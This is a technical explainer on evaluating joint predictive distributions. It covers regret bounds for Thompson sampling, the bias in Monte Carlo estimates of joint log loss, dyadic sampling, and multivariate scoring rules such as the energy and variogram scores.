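The proof starts with the KL divergence between predicting the whole future from all the data and predicting it from θₜ. The chain rule splits this divergence into a part for the next outcome and a part for everything later. In the later part, replacing θₜ and the new observation with the updated parameters can only increase the divergence, because the model computes those parameters from θₜ and the observation. Repeating this at every step shows that the lost information is no more than the sum of the marginal divergences, which is at most ε.

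A model that stores all its data satisfies the theorem trivially, so the result matters mainly for models with limited memory. If such a model can update on imagined outcomes, it can also make joint predictions the way a sequence model does. By the chain rule, the expected KL divergence of its joint prediction is also at most ε.

Kirsch and colleagues recommend marginal log loss for models that don't change after training, and they object that developers usually use models this way. Their objection fairly limits the theorem about streams, but not the result for single choices, because the film service needs joint predictions even though its model never updates.

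Models that could adapt in theory may also adapt badly in practice. In 2022, Kirsch and colleagues trained dropout networks on small sets of MNIST handwritten digits. They then used five more labelled digits to update the predictions without retraining, by giving more weight to the dropout masks that had predicted those labels well. When the digits were chosen to be informative, the update lowered accuracy by 5.7 percentage points on average, while retraining on the same digits raised it by 2.0 points. With randomly chosen digits, the update made no difference and retraining added 1.8 points. No one appears to have repeated this test in 2025 or 2026.

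Whether a decision needs joint predictions depends on how the reward combines the outcomes and on whether the model learns along the way:

| Decision | Does the model learn along the way? | What the model needs |
|---|---|---|
| Label photographs, with one point for each correct label | No | Marginal predictions |
| Recommend two films, with a payment for each one enjoyed | No | Marginal predictions |
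| Recommend two films so that the user enjoys at least one | No | Joint predictions of order 2 |
| Go camping only if both days will be dry | No | Joint predictions of order 2 |
| Stock enough spare parts for ten machines that may fail together | No | Joint predictions of order 10 |
| Predict a stream of outcomes with limited memory | Yes | Marginal predictions, but with joint information in its memory |
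| Try out actions to find the best one | Yes | Usually joint predictions |

### Choosing actions in order to learn

In a *multi-armed bandit*, a player repeatedly chooses among K actions, called arms, and sees only the reward of the chosen one. The player's *regret* is the total expected reward the player loses by not always choosing the best arm. Picking between the fair coin and the trick coin before each flip is a bandit with two arms.

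Wen and colleagues extend that game to K arms. The player knows that K − 1 of them work like the fair coin, with a reward of 1 for heads and 0 for tails, and that the last one works like the trick coin. The best plan is still to try the last arm first and keep it if it comes up heads. But all K arms have the same marginal prediction of 0.5, so a player who looks only at marginals has to pick at random and takes K tries on average to reach the last arm. Over a long game, that player's expected regret is K/4, compared with 1/4 for the best plan. With 1,000 arms, the expected regrets are 250 and 0.25.

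*Thompson sampling* is a popular way to choose arms without planning ahead. At each step, the player samples one hypothesis about all the arms from their current beliefs and takes the arm that is best under it. In this game, the last arm gives a reward of 1 in half of the sampled hypotheses, so the player soon tries it. The expected regret is 0.5 for any number of arms. *Approximate Thompson Sampling via Epistemic Neural Networks* points out that predictions of order 2 are enough to identify the last arm, because it is the only one certain to give the same reward twice.

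Thompson sampling needs to draw a hypothesis, not just a next reward. Mittal, Li and colleagues (2025) prove in *Architectural and Inferential Inductive Biases For Exchangeable Sequence Modeling* that Thompson sampling based on one-step predictions can have regret that grows in proportion to the number of steps T. With proper Thompson sampling, regret grows no faster than √T. In their example, one arm always pays 0 and another pays an unknown average plus normally distributed noise.

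Suppose the noisy arm's unknown average reward is 1 and the noise has a standard deviation of 1. After thousands of tries, a player who draws an average from their beliefs gets a number very close to 1 and keeps choosing the noisy arm. A player who draws a single reward instead gets a negative number 16% of the time and wrongly switches to the arm whose reward is 0. More data don't reduce the noise, so this player keeps losing 0.16 per step on average. Mittal and colleagues avoid this problem by using a sequence model to generate a long run of future rewards, each given those before it, and averaging them. This led to up to 60% less regret in their simulations.

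### How accurate the joint predictions have to be

For bandits whose arms pay 0 or 1, Wen and colleagues also prove that good joint predictions are enough. In their version of Thompson sampling, the model generates τ imaginary rounds, each with a reward for every arm. The player then draws a success rate for every arm from the exact beliefs that someone would hold after seeing those rounds, and takes the arm with the highest rate. Suppose that, at every step, the model's joint prediction of the τ rounds has an expected KL divergence of at most ε from the exact one. Then

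Regret(T) ≤ √(½ K T ln K) + T × [ K/√(2τ) + √(2ε) ]

The first term is the known bound for exact Thompson sampling. A step can have high regret only if the player also learns a lot from it about which arm to choose, and there are at most ln K nats to learn. The term grows with √T, so its contribution to the regret per step shrinks towards zero.

The two terms in brackets don't shrink. K/√(2τ) would remain even with a perfect model, because τ rounds don't fully determine the success rates. Wen and colleagues show that the expected error is at most 1/√(2τ) for each arm and add up the errors of all K arms. The last term, √(2ε), accounts for the model's error. They get it by using Pinsker's inequality again, this time to limit how much that error can change the probability of choosing each arm.

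With 10 arms, 10,000 imaginary rounds and ε = 0.001, the terms in brackets are 0.071 and 0.045, so the avoidable loss is at most about 0.12 per step. The first term adds 0.034 per step in a game of 10,000 steps and less in a longer one. This guarantee is useful, but it requires the model to predict 100,000 outcomes jointly with a total error of only 0.001 nats.

With 1,000 arms and 10 rounds, K/√(2τ) is 224, which makes the bound useless because the loss per step can never exceed 1. This term falls below 1 only when τ exceeds K²/2, or 500,000 rounds for 1,000 arms. Wen and colleagues describe the requirement more favourably, as predicting a number of steps on the order of K. They hold ε fixed and set τ to K/ε, but the term then becomes √(Kε/2), which still grows with K. For 1,000 arms and ε = 0.001, τ is a million rounds and the term is still 0.71.

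The bound is larger than it needs to be, partly because the proof adds up the errors for all the arms, while the loss depends on the largest one. Applying Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far averages stray from their expected values, to the largest error would replace K/√(2τ) with √(2 ln K / τ). With 1,000 arms, this lowers the term from 19 to 0.1 for 1,400 rounds. For 10 rounds the term is still 1.18, so even the better argument gives no guarantee.

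The theorem therefore doesn't cover the tests that researchers run in practice. *Approximate Thompson Sampling via Epistemic Neural Networks* reported in 2023 that joint scores of order 10 tracked regret in a simulated bandit with 1,000 arms. Those scores cover ten outcomes, but the theorem would need ten full rounds of 1,000 outcomes each. The players in that simulation also chose arms by drawing an epistemic index, without imaginary rounds, so support for the link between order-10 scores and regret has to come from the simulations.

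### Regret bounds from 2025 and 2026

Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Contextual Thompson Sampling via Generation of Missing Data*, prove a bound without the term K/√(2τ). They study series of related tasks, such as recommending each day's new articles to the readers who visit that day. A sequence model learns from past days. Before each recommendation, it fills in every outcome still missing from the day's table, which has an entry for each article and reader. The system then fits a decision rule to the completed table and follows it for the current reader. Compared with the rule that it would fit to the real table, its average regret per step is at most the bound for a perfect model plus

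√(2 × excess joint log loss)

The excess is the gap in expected joint log loss between the model and the true distribution of tasks. Developers can reduce it by training on past tasks, before the system makes any choices. Wen and colleagues' condition is harder to check in advance, because the model's predictions must be accurate after whatever history the player's choices produce.

But the excess adds up over the whole table, so this condition is also strict. Zhang and colleagues' experiments have 10 actions and 500 steps per task, or 5,000 outcomes. If the model's loss is 0.0001 nats above the minimum on each outcome, the total excess is 0.5 nats and the penalty is 1, which makes the bound useless. The theorem also assumes that the outcomes of different actions are independent given the background information. Wen and colleagues' theorem doesn't need this assumption, so it allows one arm's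 rewards to carry information about another's.

The penalty for an imperfect model doesn't shrink as T grows, and Zhang and colleagues argue that this is unavoidable in general. If a model underestimates the probability that the best action is best, Thompson sampling may hardly ever try that action and so may not correct the mistake. Computation is another obstacle. *Active Exploration via Autoregressive Generation of Missing Data* (2024), the earlier paper on which this work builds, warns that repeatedly generating so many outcomes can take a lot of computing time.

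These bounds describe the worst case, and some wrong models do no lasting harm. *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification* (2026) analyses the long-run behaviour of Thompson sampling with a wrong model and two arms. The average regret falls to zero if the player's updates reinforce the correct ranking of the arms, and otherwise it persists. In one case, the player's beliefs can converge to either of two limits, depending on chance. The size of a model's prediction error alone is therefore not enough to predict the regret.

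A model can also choose well without predicting outcomes. *OMGPT* (2025) trains a sequence model to predict the best action directly, and shows that for multi-armed bandits the regret is at most a constant times the cross-entropy loss of these predictions. An ideal model trained with this loss gives each arm the probability that it is the best one, which is also how often Thompson sampling would choose it. Training requires knowing the best action in each task, which is easy in a simulation but often impossible elsewhere. Even so, this alternative means that *Approximate Thompson Sampling via Epistemic Neural Networks* overstates the case when it describes accurate joint predictions as both necessary and sufficient for good decisions in bandits. Wen and colleagues proved that they are sufficient if they are accurate enough over enough rounds. Their example with K arms shows that marginal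 predictions of the rewards can fail, but not that joint predictions are necessary.

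## How joint likelihood is computed, and why the calculation can fail

Every bound on decision quality is calculated from a model's joint log loss. A short formula gives that loss for a coin, but for a neural network it usually has to be estimated by simulation, and the estimation error can be larger than the differences between the models being compared.

### The algorithm

Osband, Wen and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Predictive Distributions*, set out the procedure for the Neural Testbed, which generates its own data and therefore knows the true process:

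1. Draw a true process at random, generate training data from it and train the model.
2. Draw a batch of τ test inputs, and draw an outcome for each one from the true process.
3. Draw M hypotheses from the trained model, such as M dropout masks or M values of the epistemic index z.
4. For each hypothesis, multiply together the probabilities it gives to the τ outcomes.
5. Average the M products. This average, p̂, estimates the model's joint probability for the batch.
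6. Take −ln p̂, the joint log loss on the batch.
7. Repeat steps 2 to 6 for N batches, repeat everything for J processes, and average the losses.

To get the KL divergence from the true process, one averages ln(p/p̂), where p is the probability that the process gave to the batch and p̂ is the model's probability for it. Osband and colleagues used 10 processes, 1,000 batches and 1,000 hypotheses for each combination of three noise levels and seven training-set sizes, so testing one version of a method means training 210 models. Adding batches reduces only part of the random error, because all the batches from one process share the same trained model.

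A cruder version of step 4 would draw a definite label from each hypothesis for every input, then count how often all τ labels match the real ones. *Epistemic Neural Networks* writes the joint prediction of a Bayesian neural network this way. For the uniform-bias coin, a particular sequence of five heads and five tails has a probability of 1/2,772, so a thousand draws will usually contain no match. With the same number of draws, multiplying the probabilities gives an estimate that is typically within about 3% of the right answer.

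The products can also become too small for a computer to store. In the common 32-bit format, the probability of 150 fair coin flips rounds to zero. *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) avoids this in a similar calculation by working with logarithms throughout. If aₘ is the sum of the log probabilities under hypothesis m, and a* is the largest of these sums, then

ln p̂ = a* + ln [ Σ exp(aₘ − a*) ] − ln M

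The largest term inside the brackets is always 1, so the sum can't round to zero.

The algorithm needs a model with hypotheses it can sample, and *Experts Don't Cheat* (2024) points out that not all neural networks have them. A sequence model doesn't need sampling, because the chain rule gives its joint probability directly. *Efficient Autoregressive Inference for Transformer Probabilistic Models* (2025) computes all the chain-rule terms for K outcomes in one pass through the network. With N earlier data points as context, the computation grows in proportion to N² + KN + K², so ten outcomes take little more computation than one when the context is long. Using the chain rule removes the sampling error, but a trained network may give the same outcomes a different joint probability if their order changes.

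### Why a noisy average overstates the loss

The average p̂ is an unbiased estimate of the joint probability, but its logarithm is a biased estimate of the log probability. Suppose the true joint probability is 0.10 and the estimate is equally likely to be 0.05 or 0.15. The losses are then 3.00 and 1.90 nats, which average 2.45, while the true loss is 2.30. *Prediction-Oriented Sequential Bayesian Design of Physical Experiments Informed by Computer Models* (2026) uses Jensen's inequality to prove that the logarithm of such an average is always too low in expectation, so the expected loss is too high.

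How much too high depends on how widely the products vary between hypotheses. Let s be their standard deviation divided by their mean. *Neural Importance Sampling for Rapid and Reliable Gravitational-Wave Inference* (2022) expands the logarithm around the true value and finds that the expected error is roughly

s² / (2M)

For ten heads from the uniform-bias coin, a hypothesis with bias θ gives a product of θ¹⁰. The mean of θ¹⁰ is 1/11 and the mean of its square is 1/21, so s² = 121/21 − 1 = 4.8. The true loss is 2.40 nats, and the estimate from 1,000 hypotheses is too high by only 0.0024 nats.

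Suppose the batch holds ten such coins, each flipped ten times, and every flip lands heads. The ratio 121/21 applies once for each coin, so s² is about (121/21)¹⁰, or 4 × 10⁷. For M = 1,000, the formula would give an error of 20,000 nats, which means only that the approximation has failed. The true loss is 24.0 nats, and the algorithm would give about 34 on average. Nearly all of the true joint probability comes from hypotheses in which all ten coins strongly favour heads, and a thousand draws will hardly ever include one. Reducing the error to 0.02 nats would take about a billion draws. A hundred heads is an extreme outcome, but s² is still around 24,000 for a typical mix of heads and tails.

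*Epistemic Neural Networks* gives the exponential growth of computation with τ as a reason to keep batches small, and *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (2024) repeats it. The coin example suggests that the computation grows exponentially with the number of separate unknowns in the batch, and therefore with τ only if each new input brings a new unknown. If one flips a single coin 100 times instead of ten and always gets heads, s² rises only from 4.8 to 50.

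In an example from Osband and colleagues, each input has a fixed yes/no answer, and the model assigns equal probability to all 2^τ combinations of answers for a batch of τ inputs. Each hypothesis gives the batch a probability of 1 if all its answers are right and 0 otherwise. For τ = 10, the true loss is 6.93 nats, but there is a 38% chance that none of 1,000 sampled hypotheses matches, in which case the estimated loss is infinite.

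Osband and colleagues suggest a different method for τ of 10 or more. It sorts the M hypotheses into groups with random cuts through the space of their predictions. Within each group, it averages the probabilities for each input and multiplies these averages. It then weights each group's result by the group's share of the hypotheses. This helps because a group can give a sensible probability to combinations that none of its members predicted. But the method treats outcomes as independent within each group, so it discards some real dependence. With one group it reduces to multiplying the marginals, and with one hypothesis per group it is the ordinary algorithm. Osband and colleagues conjecture, but don't prove, that the method is accurate under suitable conditions. They say the number of possible groups should be much smaller than M. They followed this rule on simulated data, with 128 groups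 for 1,000 hypotheses, but allowed 1,024 groups on real data.

### How much the error matters

*Neural Importance Sampling for Rapid and Reliable Gravitational-Wave Inference* calls the bias "completely negligible in practice" because it shrinks in proportion to 1/M, while the random error shrinks only in proportion to 1/√M. This is reasonable for a single estimate with a small spread. For ten heads and 1,000 hypotheses, the random error is 0.07 nats, about thirty times the bias. But a joint test averages the loss over many batches, which reduces the random error and not the bias. Averaging over 1,000 such batches, with fresh hypotheses for each, reduces the random error to 0.002 nats and leaves the bias unchanged.

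Sampling error also makes comparisons between models unfair. If a model's output doesn't depend on z, it has no sampling error, because all its hypotheses give the same product. The error can be large for a model with many varied hypotheses, so the calculation penalises the models that express the most uncertainty about the true process. Comparing a model's joint loss with the loss from multiplying its marginals is also unfair. Both losses come out too high, but the joint loss usually has the larger error, which makes the dependence between the model's predictions look less useful than it is.

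When the algorithm makes a large error, it usually overstates the loss. *Importance Weighted Autoencoders* (2015) shows that the chance of overestimating a log probability by more than b nats is at most e^−b. The algorithm therefore understates a loss by three nats or more at most 5% of the time, but no similar limit applies to overstating it.

Several corrections exist. *Doubly Reparameterized Gradient Estimators for Monte Carlo Objectives* (2018) describes the *jackknife*, which computes ln p̂ from all M hypotheses and again with each one left out:

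M × ln p̂ − (M − 1) × (average of ln p̂ with one hypothesis left out)

If the bias is proportional to 1/M, it cancels, but the random error increases. *Efficient Debiased Evidence Estimation by Multilevel Monte Carlo Sampling* (2020) removes the bias completely. The method starts with a rough estimate from a few draws, then adds randomly chosen corrections from larger samples, weighted so that the result is right on average.

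One can also estimate s² from the hypotheses already drawn and use that estimate to subtract the expected error. Heinzel and Vitale (2025), in *When (not) to trust Monte Carlo approximations for hierarchical Bayesian inference*, derive such a correction for studies of gravitational waves, where a similar average enters the calculation through a different formula. For joint log loss, the correction works only if the draws include the hypotheses that contribute most to the average. An estimate of s² from M draws cannot exceed about M, so the correction is at most about half a nat, while the error in the example with a hundred heads is ten nats.

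The simplest check is to use more hypotheses and see whether the loss falls. *Nested Multilevel Monte Carlo with Preintegration for Efficient Risk Estimation* (2026) gives the same 1/M rate for a broad class of such calculations, so doubling M should halve the bias once M is large enough. Osband and colleagues ran this check in *Evaluating High-Order Predictive Distributions in Deep Learning* and judged 10,000 hypotheses sufficient for their simplest simulations. In *Epistemic Neural Networks*, the epinet's joint loss on photographs was still falling at M = 1,000, the number used for the main results, so those results slightly understate what the epinet could do with more computing.

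### Zero probabilities and small ensembles

Infinite losses can also arise without sampling. A classifier that bases its probabilities on the five most similar training examples gives "no" a probability of zero if all five are labeled "yes". If the answer is "no" even once in such a case, the classifier's average loss is infinite. Osband and colleagues avoided this by limiting the probabilities from two such classifiers to between 0.01 and 0.99. Each confident mistake then has a loss of 4.6 nats. With a lower limit of 0.001 the loss would be 6.9 nats, so the score depends partly on the tester's choice of limit.

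Averaging over every member of an ensemble of K networks leaves no sampling error, but a small ensemble may not contain a member that fits the whole batch. *Position* uses a standard inequality for mixtures: the average of K products is at most the largest product and at least that product divided by K. The ensemble's joint loss is therefore at least the best member's loss on the batch, and at most that loss plus ln K, which is 2.3 nats for ten members and 4.6 for a hundred. So averaging can't compensate when every member does badly on some part of the batch.

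Suppose ten yes/no questions have unrelated, unpredictable answers, and each of ten networks gives a probability of 0.99 to its own random answer to each question. The best network gets 7.4 answers right on average, and the ensemble's joint loss is about 14 nats. Predicting 50:50 for each question would give a loss of only 6.93 nats, and even the mistake of averaging the networks' probabilities before multiplying would give about 7.5. The ensemble does so badly because it gives high probability to at most ten of the 1,024 possible combinations of answers, and so predicts strong dependence between unrelated answers. A small ensemble can therefore have a high joint loss because it predicts dependence that doesn't exist, as well as because it misses dependence that does.

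### When the test inputs are unrelated

Even an exact calculation reveals little about dependence if the test inputs are mostly unrelated, as with the bag of uniform-bias coins. Let B be the number of coins in the bag, and suppose each coin goes back into the bag after its flip. One forecaster updates correctly on each coin, and the other treats every flip as an independent 50:50 event.

The limit of order τ³/B on the gap between their joint losses is Proposition 1 of Osband and colleagues, and its proof is short:

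- If no coin appears twice in the batch, both forecasters make the same prediction, because flips of different coins are independent.
- The chance that some coin appears twice is at most τ(τ − 1)/(2B), since there are τ(τ − 1)/2 pairs of draws and each pair matches with probability 1/B.
- When a coin does repeat, the independent forecaster's average excess is at most its whole loss, τ ln 2.

With 1,000 coins and τ = 10, a coin repeats in about 4.4% of batches, and multiplying the limits in the last two steps gives a limit of 0.31 nats. The actual excess is only about 0.0025 nats, because a batch with a repeat usually has just one, which adds 0.057 nats on average. The test could still detect the gap between the forecasters with around 3,000 batches, when the expected gap would reach twice its standard error. But a difference in marginal predictions of 0.0003 nats per outcome would be enough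 to hide it.

The batch size τ has to grow with the square root of the number of coins B, because the number of repeats grows as τ²/(2B). The same reasoning explains the birthday problem, where 23 people are enough for an even chance that two share a birthday. With 1,000 coins, an even chance of a repeat takes 38 draws. Osband and colleagues remark that it may suffice for τ to grow "cubicly" with the number of coins, which for 1,000 coins would mean batches of a billion flips. That is far more than necessary, and it doesn't follow from their bound. They may have meant the cube root, since the bound guarantees a small excess only while τ is well below the cube root of B. But that would be too few flips, because the cube root of 1,000 is 10, and batches of 10 give an excess of only 0.0025 nats.

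Even square-root growth requires too many draws when inputs have many dimensions. If we cut the range of each input variable into ten parts and treat each resulting cell as a separate coin, three variables give 1,000 cells and ten variables give ten billion. With ten billion cells, a likely repeat takes over 100,000 draws. The number of draws needed can grow more slowly if distant inputs are related. For example, D noise-free observations at linearly independent points are enough to determine a linear function of D variables. But a batch of ten random inputs is too small to reveal much in either case.

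By the chain rule, a joint score can provide more information than marginal scores only if earlier outcomes in the batch help predict later ones. Osband and colleagues address this by choosing test inputs whose earlier outcomes do help predict later ones.

### Drawing the batch from a few anchors

Their method first draws κ (kappa) inputs at random, called *anchor points*. It then fills the batch by drawing τ times from the anchors, uniformly and with replacement, and samples a separate outcome from the true process for each draw. If κ is smaller than τ, at least one input must repeat. As κ grows, the method approaches ordinary sampling.

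With one anchor, every batch consists of repeated flips of a single coin. This exposes a forecaster who treats flips as independent, but not one who ignores which coin is which and acts as if the bag held only one coin, with a uniformly distributed bias. This second forecaster gets the best possible score with one anchor, whatever the value of τ (Proposition 2), because each batch does contain only one coin and so the prediction is exactly right. Yet after ten heads from one coin, the same forecaster would give a probability of 11/12 to heads from any other coin, and would never have a reason to prefer one coin to another.

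*Dyadic sampling* uses two anchors. An even split of ten flips gives five flips of each coin. The independent forecaster loses 0.37 nats on each set of five, or 0.74 nats in total, about 300 times as much as with ordinary sampling. The forecaster who thinks all coins are the same now loses as well. The excess losses, compared with exact Bayesian predictions, are:

| Ten flips | Treats all flips as independent | Treats all coins as the same coin |
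|---|---|---|
| One coin, ten flips | 1.08 | 0 |
| Two coins, five flips each | 0.74 | 0.57 |
| Ten coins, one flip each | 0 | 0.52 |

Only the two-coin batch penalises both mistakes. In practice the splits are random, and the independent forecaster's penalty averages 0.77 nats, slightly more than with an even split. More anchors would also penalise both forecasters as long as some coins repeat, but the penalty for ignoring dependence would shrink, to 0.28 nats with five coins flipped twice each.

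Dyadic sampling also reduces sampling error, because each batch has only two unknown biases. If all ten flips land heads, s² is 9.7, so 1,000 hypotheses give an error of about 0.005 nats. It takes less computation too, since a network processes only two distinct inputs per hypothesis.

Researchers have since used dyadic sampling for other kinds of prediction. *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (2024) applied it to predictions of which of two answers a person would prefer, and *A Planning Framework for Adaptive Labeling* (2025) applied it to numerical outcomes, with τ = 10. The second paper describes it as an effective estimator of the joint log loss, which is misleading if that means the loss on ordinary batches. Dyadic sampling measures the joint loss on a different set of batches, and by design it gives a very different value for the bag of coins.

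### Are pairs enough?

Osband and colleagues argue that two anchors should usually suffice, and support this with *Gaussian processes*, which are random functions whose values at any set of inputs follow a joint normal distribution. The means and the covariances between pairs determine such a distribution completely. Suppose the true process and the model are both Gaussian processes with normally distributed noise and finitely many inputs. For large τ, the repeated outcomes nearly reveal the function's values at the two anchors, and the dyadic score approaches the KL divergence between the right beliefs about those values and the model's beliefs. If this divergence is small for every pair of anchors, the model has nearly the right means and covariances, and so nearly the right distribution over whole functions.

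One weak step is inferring from a small average that the value is small for every pair. A thousand inputs form about half a million pairs, so a serious error on a few of them would barely change the average.

Small errors about correlation can also add up. Take 1,000 normally distributed outcomes with a correlation of 0.01 between every pair. A model that ignores the correlation loses 0.00005 nats on any one pair, which no realistic test would detect. On all 1,000 outcomes together, it loses 3.8 nats, and it underestimates the standard deviation of their sum by a factor of 3.3. An insurer who used that model to predict total claims would greatly underestimate the chance of very large losses.

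Outside Gaussian processes, a model can predict every pair of outcomes perfectly and still be wrong about three together, as with the two coin flips and the third outcome that depends on whether they match. Dyadic sampling can't detect this error because a batch with two anchors never contains all three outcomes. Osband and colleagues call dyadic sampling a heuristic and write that it is "certainly possible" to design models that score very well on it but very badly on joint predictions with large τ.

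A more practical concern is that random anchors are mostly unrelated. For a linear function of 100 variables with random weights, the values at two random inputs typically have a correlation of about 0.1, positive or negative. Ignoring this correlation lowers the joint log-likelihood by about 0.005 nats on average, however often one repeats the two inputs. Dyadic sampling is good at finding models that don't learn from repeats of the same input, and models that wrongly link different inputs. It is much weaker at checking whether a model has the right dependence between different inputs, which the film service needed to check.

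The repeats also make cheating possible, as Osband and colleagues acknowledge in *Epistemic Neural Networks*. Data sets usually record one label per photograph, so all copies of a photograph in a batch get the same label. Someone could take an ordinary classifier and add a rule that identical inputs always have identical labels. If the classifier gives the right label a probability of 0.7 on both anchors, multiplying its marginals over ten inputs gives a loss of 3.57 nats. Adding the rule lowers the loss to 0.71 nats without teaching the classifier anything new about photographs.

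To make this harder, Osband and colleagues also tested an *augmented* version, which randomly crops and flips each copy of a photograph but keeps the original label. The rule about identical inputs no longer works, though a rule that recognises crops of the same photograph would. The ranking of their models stayed the same.

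## Scores and calibration checks for forecasts given as samples

Many forecasting systems output scenarios instead of probabilities. A weather model might produce 50 scenarios for tomorrow, each with a temperature for every station in a country. The scenarios show how temperatures at different stations vary together, but they come without a probability density, so forecasters can't compute the joint log loss directly. They could first fit a density to the scenarios, but Ziel and Berk (2019), in *Multivariate Forecasting Evaluation*, warn that the result depends heavily on the fitting method. Forecasters therefore use scores that need only samples, along with calibration checks that compare the real outcome with the scenarios.

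### Proper scoring rules

A *scoring rule* S(F, y) gives a loss to the forecast F when the outcome is y. It is *proper* if no forecast has a lower expected loss than the true distribution G:

E[S(G, Y)] ≤ E[S(F, Y)] for every forecast F, where Y follows G

A score is *strictly proper* if every forecast other than the true distribution has a higher expected loss, as with log loss. A score that gives every forecast a zero is also proper, so a proper score need not distinguish good forecasts from bad ones, as Pinson and Tastu (2013) stress in *Discrimination ability of the Energy score*.

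For a single numerical outcome, the usual sample-based score is the *continuous ranked probability score*, or CRPS:

CRPS(F, y) = E|X − y| − ½ E|X − X′|

Here X and X′ are independent draws from the forecast. The CRPS is strictly proper for one outcome. Forecasters often average it over several outcomes. The average is still proper but not strictly proper, because it uses only the marginal predictions and so can't detect errors in the dependence between outcomes.

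### The energy score

The *energy score* replaces the differences in the CRPS with straight-line distances between whole vectors of outcomes:

ES(F, y) = E‖X − y‖ − ½ E‖X − X′‖

The first term of the energy score is the average distance from the scenarios to what happened. On its own, it would favour putting every scenario at one central point. The second term offsets this by rewarding distance between scenarios. The score is strictly proper as long as these average distances are finite, so with unlimited data it would detect any error. Outcomes with large numerical ranges dominate the distances, so it makes sense to put all outcomes on a similar scale first.

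With M scenarios x₁, …, x_M, a common estimate is

(1/M) Σᵢ ‖xᵢ − y‖ − (1/(2M²)) Σᵢ Σⱼ ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖

The double sum includes the zero distance from each scenario to itself, so the second term is too small. For a correct forecast, this makes the score too high by a fraction 1/M on average, or 2% with 50 scenarios. Dividing by 2M(M − 1) instead of 2M² removes the bias. The correction matters most when the competing forecasts have different numbers of scenarios.

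### The variogram score

The *variogram score* looks at the gaps between pairs of outcomes:

VS(F, y) = Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢⱼ ( |yᵢ − yⱼ|^p − E|Xᵢ − Xⱼ|^p )²

The variogram score takes the gap between each pair of observed values, raised to the power p, and compares it with the average of the same quantity over the scenarios. Common choices for p are 0.5, 1 and 2. The weights wᵢⱼ can give some pairs more influence, such as stations that are close together. If two stations always have similar temperatures, scenarios with large gaps between the two stations make the score worse.

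The variogram score is proper but not strictly proper. Adding five degrees to every temperature in every scenario doesn't change the gaps between temperatures, so the score stays the same. The score also uses only pairs of outcomes, so it can't detect when a third outcome depends on whether two coin flips match.

Errors in the variances and the correlation can also cancel. If two normal outcomes each have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.8, their difference has variance 0.4. The difference between two independent normal outcomes with variance 0.2 each has the same distribution. A forecast with both the variances and the correlation wrong can therefore get the best possible variogram score for every p.

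A third option, the *Dawid–Sebastiani score*, uses the mean vector μ and the covariance matrix Σ of the scenarios:

DS(F, y) = ln det Σ + (y − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (y − μ)

For normal forecasts, this score is twice the log loss, apart from a constant. It depends only on the forecast's means and covariances, and the covariance matrix can't be inverted unless there are more scenarios than outcomes. *Score-optimized copula coupling for multivariate ensemble post-processing* (Lakatos, 2026) gets around the inversion problem by using a simplified estimate of the inverse matrix.

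### One error under several scores

If two outcomes each follow the standard normal distribution and have a correlation of 0.8, a forecast that treats them as independent has an expected log loss 0.51 nats higher than the correct forecast (−½ ln(1 − 0.8²)). Its expected energy score is only 2.9% higher, at 0.868 instead of 0.843. It puts the expected squared difference between the outcomes at 2.0 instead of 0.4, which makes its expected variogram score with p = 2 nine times as large. With p = 0.5, the score is 2.36 times as large.

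If the outcomes are instead independent and the forecast has a correlation of 0.8, log loss rises by 1.27 nats, because the forecast gives very low density to outcomes that are far apart, which are now common. The expected energy score rises by the same 0.025 as before, because swapping the forecast and the truth never changes the expected penalty, E‖X − Y‖ − ½ E‖X − X′‖ − ½ E‖Y − Y′‖, where Y and Y′ are independent draws from the truth.

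A rise of 2.9% sounds much harder to notice than one of 136%, but what matters is how large the gap is compared with the random variation between test cases. The table gives the approximate number of cases at which the expected gap reaches twice its standard error, if one computes each score exactly instead of from samples:

| Score | True correlation 0.8, forecast 0 | Cases needed | True correlation 0, forecast 0.8 | Cases needed |
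|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log loss | +0.51 nats | 10 | +1.27 nats | 20 |
| Energy score | +2.9% | 8 | +2.8% | 22 |
| Variogram score, p = 0.5 | +136% | 12 | +61% | 26 |

With so few cases, the standard error is only rough, and small differences between the counts mean little. But the energy score is clearly not forty times worse than the variogram score at detecting this error, although the percentages could give that impression.

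### Studies of how well the scores detect wrong correlations

Forecasters have argued about the energy score largely because it rises so little when a forecast gets the correlation wrong. Pinson and Tastu simulated 1,000 cases with two normally distributed outcomes and compared the scores of right and wrong forecasts. When the true correlation was 0.8, forecasting any other correlation between 0 and 1 raised the energy score by less than 4%. They also proved that if two outcomes are perfectly correlated, treating them as independent raises the expected score by only 7.4%. The corresponding increase is larger with more outcomes but stays below 15%. Errors in the mean had far larger effects, but the graph of these effects includes errors of up to about 15 standard deviations, and few real forecasters would make errors that large.

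Ziel and Berk object that a relative change doesn't measure the ability to detect an error, because adding a constant to a score changes every percentage without changing any comparison between forecasts. They repeated the simulation with 512 test cases and used the *Diebold–Mariano statistic*, which is the average gap between two forecasts' scores divided by its standard error. With a true correlation of 0, the energy score reached a statistic of about 4 once the forecast correlation was at least 0.4 or at most −0.5. The Dawid–Sebastiani score, which suits normal outcomes perfectly, did only slightly better. The variogram score with p = 1 reached that level only when the forecast correlation was at least 0.6 or at most −0.5.

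In a second simulation, Ziel and Berk chose errors in the mean, variance and correlation that each raised log loss by 0.35 nats, which makes it fairer to compare a score's sensitivity to them. Over 256 test cases, the average statistic was between about 3 and 8 for the energy score, compared with 5 to 9 for the Dawid–Sebastiani score. The variogram score did not detect a shift common to both outcomes.

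Other studies favour the variogram score. Scheuerer and Hamill, who introduced it in 2015, tested forecasts of 5 or 15 outcomes, and according to Alexander, Coulon and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Discrimination Ability of Proper Multivariate Scoring Rules*, only the version with p = 0.5 avoided ranking a wrong forecast above the right one. Alexander and colleagues then ran a more realistic comparison, fitting eight forecasting models to exchange rates, interest rates and commodity prices, with eight series in each data set. Each model in turn served as the truth and generated 5,000 outcomes per test date, and the comparison measured how well each score distinguished that model from the other seven. The variogram score with p = 0.5 did best overall. But the models differed in their marginals as well as their dependence, so this result doesn't show which score is best at detecting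 wrong correlations.

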